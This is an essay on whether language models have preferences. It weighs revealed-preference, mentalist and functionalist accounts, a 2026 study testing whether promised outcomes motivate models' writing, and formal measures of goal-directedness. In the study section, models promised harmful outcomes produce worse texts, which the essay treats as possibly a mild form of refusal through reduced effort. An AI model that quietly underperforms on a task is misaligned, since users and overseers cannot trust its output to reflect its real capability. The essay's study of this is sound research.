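Many economists think that having preferences just means making choices that fit some objective. This view is called revealed preference theory, and Thoma (2021) defends a version of it in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. On this view, someone prefers tea to coffee, roughly, if they choose tea when offered both, or would if offered both. Utilities are a convenient summary of such choices and need not describe anything in the mind.

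This view is appealing because it is general. People choose out of habit, on impulse and after long thought, and researchers have applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory that ignores how a choice comes about can cover all of these cases. Thoma writes that it applies to every consistent chooser, "no matter what their psychology".

If preference just means consistent choice, the argument from axioms holds almost by definition. A language model that chooses consistently from a range of menus has preferences over the options, and its utilities are whatever numbers best summarize its choices. These utilities help predict its answers to similar prompts, but they give no reason to think that the model would mind getting its second choice.

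Even on this view, we have to specify what the options are. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that we must describe them in a way that fits what the chooser believes. Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) retells the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. If we recorded this as a preference for wasabi, we would make bad predictions about what Sam will choose to eat next.

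This concession matters a lot for language models, because a model that answers "Denver" might be treating the prompt as a question of fact, as a request to guess what the user would say, or as a choice of where to go. A defender of revealed preference can deny that the model in the population task prefers large cities, on the grounds that its options were answers to a factual question. But this argument requires evidence of how the model interpreted the prompt, which its answers alone may not provide.

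Thoma's main argument against treating these preferences as mental states is that they are too detailed. Someone who usually drinks coffee may drink tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To describe this person as consistent, we have to distinguish coffee on a relaxed morning from coffee before a meeting, and add further options such as coffee when there is enough left for a flatmate. People rarely have an attitude toward each of these. They have a few broader attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee and wanting to stay calm, which we can try to infer from the pattern of their choices.

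This seems right for language models too. We can make a model's answers consistent by treating tea on each prompt as a new option, but it is hard to believe that the model has a separate attitude toward each of these options. It is simpler to suppose that it has one broad tendency, perhaps to favor whichever option comes first.

### Preference as a mental state

The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes the opposite view, that a person prefers tea to coffee if they judge tea to be better overall, taking into account everything they consider relevant. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also argue that preferences are real mental states. We can't observe them directly, but we can't observe electrons directly either, and we accept that electrons exist because our best theories need them. On this view, preferences don't consist of choices, but choices are evidence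 of them, as fossils are evidence of how life evolved.

If this is right, passing the axioms is one piece of evidence among several, and we have to compare preference with other explanations, such as knowledge, prediction and training. We can also use evidence other than choices. Dietrich and List see no reason to exclude what people say or measurements of their brains, and they point out that new kinds of evidence can sometimes distinguish theories that predict the same choices. Language models suit this approach unusually well because researchers can inspect every number inside them. But Dietrich and List also warn against reducing mental states to brain processes. By the same reasoning, a high logit is not automatically a preference, even though we can read it exactly.

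Beck sets out two common arguments for the mental view. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For example, a vegetarian orders falafel only if they believe it contains no meat. The second is that a preference should explain a choice. If my preference for the vegetarian dish is just my choosing it, saying I chose it because I preferred it explains nothing.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the second argument by saying that an explanation can bring many separate choices under one pattern without identifying a cause. Fitted utilities do this for language models when one list of numbers accounts for thousands of answers. A list of populations does the same for the city questions, so we can't tell from unification whether the pattern concerns values or facts.

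Functionalism is the version of the mental view that is easiest to apply to machines. It defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. A preference for vegetarian food is then any state that combines with beliefs about the menu to produce orders of vegetarian food. To test for one, a researcher can take a model that tends to choose falafel for itself and tell it that this restaurant puts lamb in the falafel. A model with a preference for vegetarian food should switch to another dish, whereas one that merely tends to write "falafel" after such prompts should not. A model that is good at predicting what vegetarians order would also switch, so a switch rules out only the simplest alternative explanation.

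Some philosophers doubt that the two camps are far apart. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist claims collapse into claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, which is close to what revealed preference theorists wanted. The philosopher Francesco Guala proposes a middle position, in which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can arise from quite different mechanisms. A language model could have preferences in this sense. Consistent answers to one kind of question would not be enough to support that claim, because such a disposition should also show up in other tasks.

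### Do favorite outcomes motivate models?

The June 2026 study *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. It fitted utilities to the models' choices among outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or adopting a certain policy, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompts described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

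Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome they promised. One promised an outcome from the top third of the tested model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two resulting texts was better, with the promises hidden and the texts shown in both orders. If the tested models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better when promised the ones they ranked higher.

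The study also varied the prompts in other ways, to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice:

| Text tested | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the tested text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome promised | Low-ranked outcome promised | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
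| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The figures leave out ties. The promised outcome had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal to do well had a clear effect in 25 of them. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and the models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than for a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason first didn't help on the essays, the only task where this was tested.

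This is good evidence that the fitted utilities do not work as incentives for writing. The appeal to do well rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best. The harmful outcomes show that a promise can affect the quality of the text, but training had probably taught the models to avoid these causes, so the effect may be a milder form of refusal.

It is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences at all. A preference leads to effort only in someone who believes the effort will help. A model may not expect a better essay to save any pandas, and a person who entered an obviously fictional competition might not try harder for the pandas either. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even a low-ranked outcome saved lives, so many comparisons were between a good outcome and a better one. The study also cites work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences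 predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. The rankings may therefore affect what models recommend without affecting how hard they try.

The conclusion also depends on what we mean by a preference. For a revealed preference theorist, the models still have preferences over the outcomes, and the study shows only that we can't use them to predict essay quality. On the functionalist view, the result is stronger evidence against the models having preferences, since motivating action is a large part of what a preference does.

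### Agents and devices

Another approach is to compare preference with a rival explanation of the same behavior. Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system in two ways. As a device, it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. As an agent, it is something that pursues a goal, described by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, it is

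P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

A model might judge seven moral principles in all 21 pairs and give answers that match a single ranking. Under a simple agent hypothesis, the model always follows one of the 5,040 possible rankings, each equally probable, so these answers have a probability of 1/5,040. Under a simple device hypothesis, every pattern of 21 answers is equally probable, so they have a probability of 1/2,097,152. If the two hypotheses were equally probable before the answers were seen, the probability that the model is an agent is now 99.8 percent.

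This method replaces the vague second premise with a definite alternative. It also penalizes explanations that can fit anything. If the agent could have different utilities on every prompt, it could produce any pattern of answers. The agent hypothesis would then give these answers the same probability as the alternative does, 1/2,097,152, and its own probability would stay at 50 percent.

But the result depends heavily on which devices we consider. Suppose the prompts always list the principles in the same order, and the answers match that order. If the device hypothesis includes the rule "pick whichever comes first" with a prior probability of 1 percent, the device becomes about 50 times as probable as the agent, because that rule predicts all 21 answers. A researcher who hadn't thought of position bias would have been almost certain that the answers came from an agent.

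Sometimes no amount of data can show whether a system is a device or an agent. A device that compares populations and an agent whose goal is to name the larger city give the same answers to every question, so only our prior probabilities can distinguish them. Inferring which goal an agent has runs into the same problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behavior fits many combinations of reward and planner. Orseau and colleagues demonstrated their method on objects moving around a small grid, and it would be much harder to list the plausible devices for a language model.

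### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, shows how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a choice from n options, the score is

max over β of the average of [log p(c) − log(1/n)]

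where c is the option the system chose and p(c) is the probability of that option under Boltzmann rationality with the given goal. When there are several decisions in a row, the measure uses the soft values of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and adds up the scores. If we don't know the goal, we try a set of candidate utility functions and take the highest score.

Consider a coin tosser, a chooser that always takes the first option, and one that picks tea 80 percent of the time in either order. Each chooses between tea and coffee, with both orders equally common:

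| Chooser | Score if utility depends on the drink | Score if utility depends on position |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the first option | 0 | 0.69 |
| Favors tea | 0.19 | 0 |

The highest possible score here is log 2, or 0.69. The measure has two advantages over the axioms. First, constant 50–50 choices score zero because no goal helps to predict them, even though they satisfy every form of transitivity. Second, the score always refers to a particular goal, so a researcher has to say whether the claim is about drinks or positions. By definition, a system also can't score above zero for a goal that its decisions don't affect, so a model choosing between drinks can't count as pursuing good weather.

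The measure's usefulness depends on the list of candidate goals. If any utility function over the options is allowed, the score on a single menu of three options is log 3 minus the entropy of the choices. The spinner that lands on tea, coffee and juice with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.07, and one that always lands on tea gets the maximum of 1.10. This is the same problem that single menus raised earlier. The measure also gives the same score to a system that reliably gets the worst outcome as to one that reliably gets the best, because β may be negative.

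Knowledge and prediction can produce high scores too. A model that always names the larger of two cities gets the maximum score if each answer's utility is the city's population. A perfect predictor of one customer's drink orders scores as high as the customer. We could reasonably say the first model pursues correct answers and the second pursues accurate predictions, but neither pursuit is a preference for cities or drinks.

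A score also applies only to the situations where the researcher observed the system. The seven models in the incentive study would score well on the original choice prompts if we used their fitted utilities as the goal, but those utilities would barely help us predict how well the models wrote.
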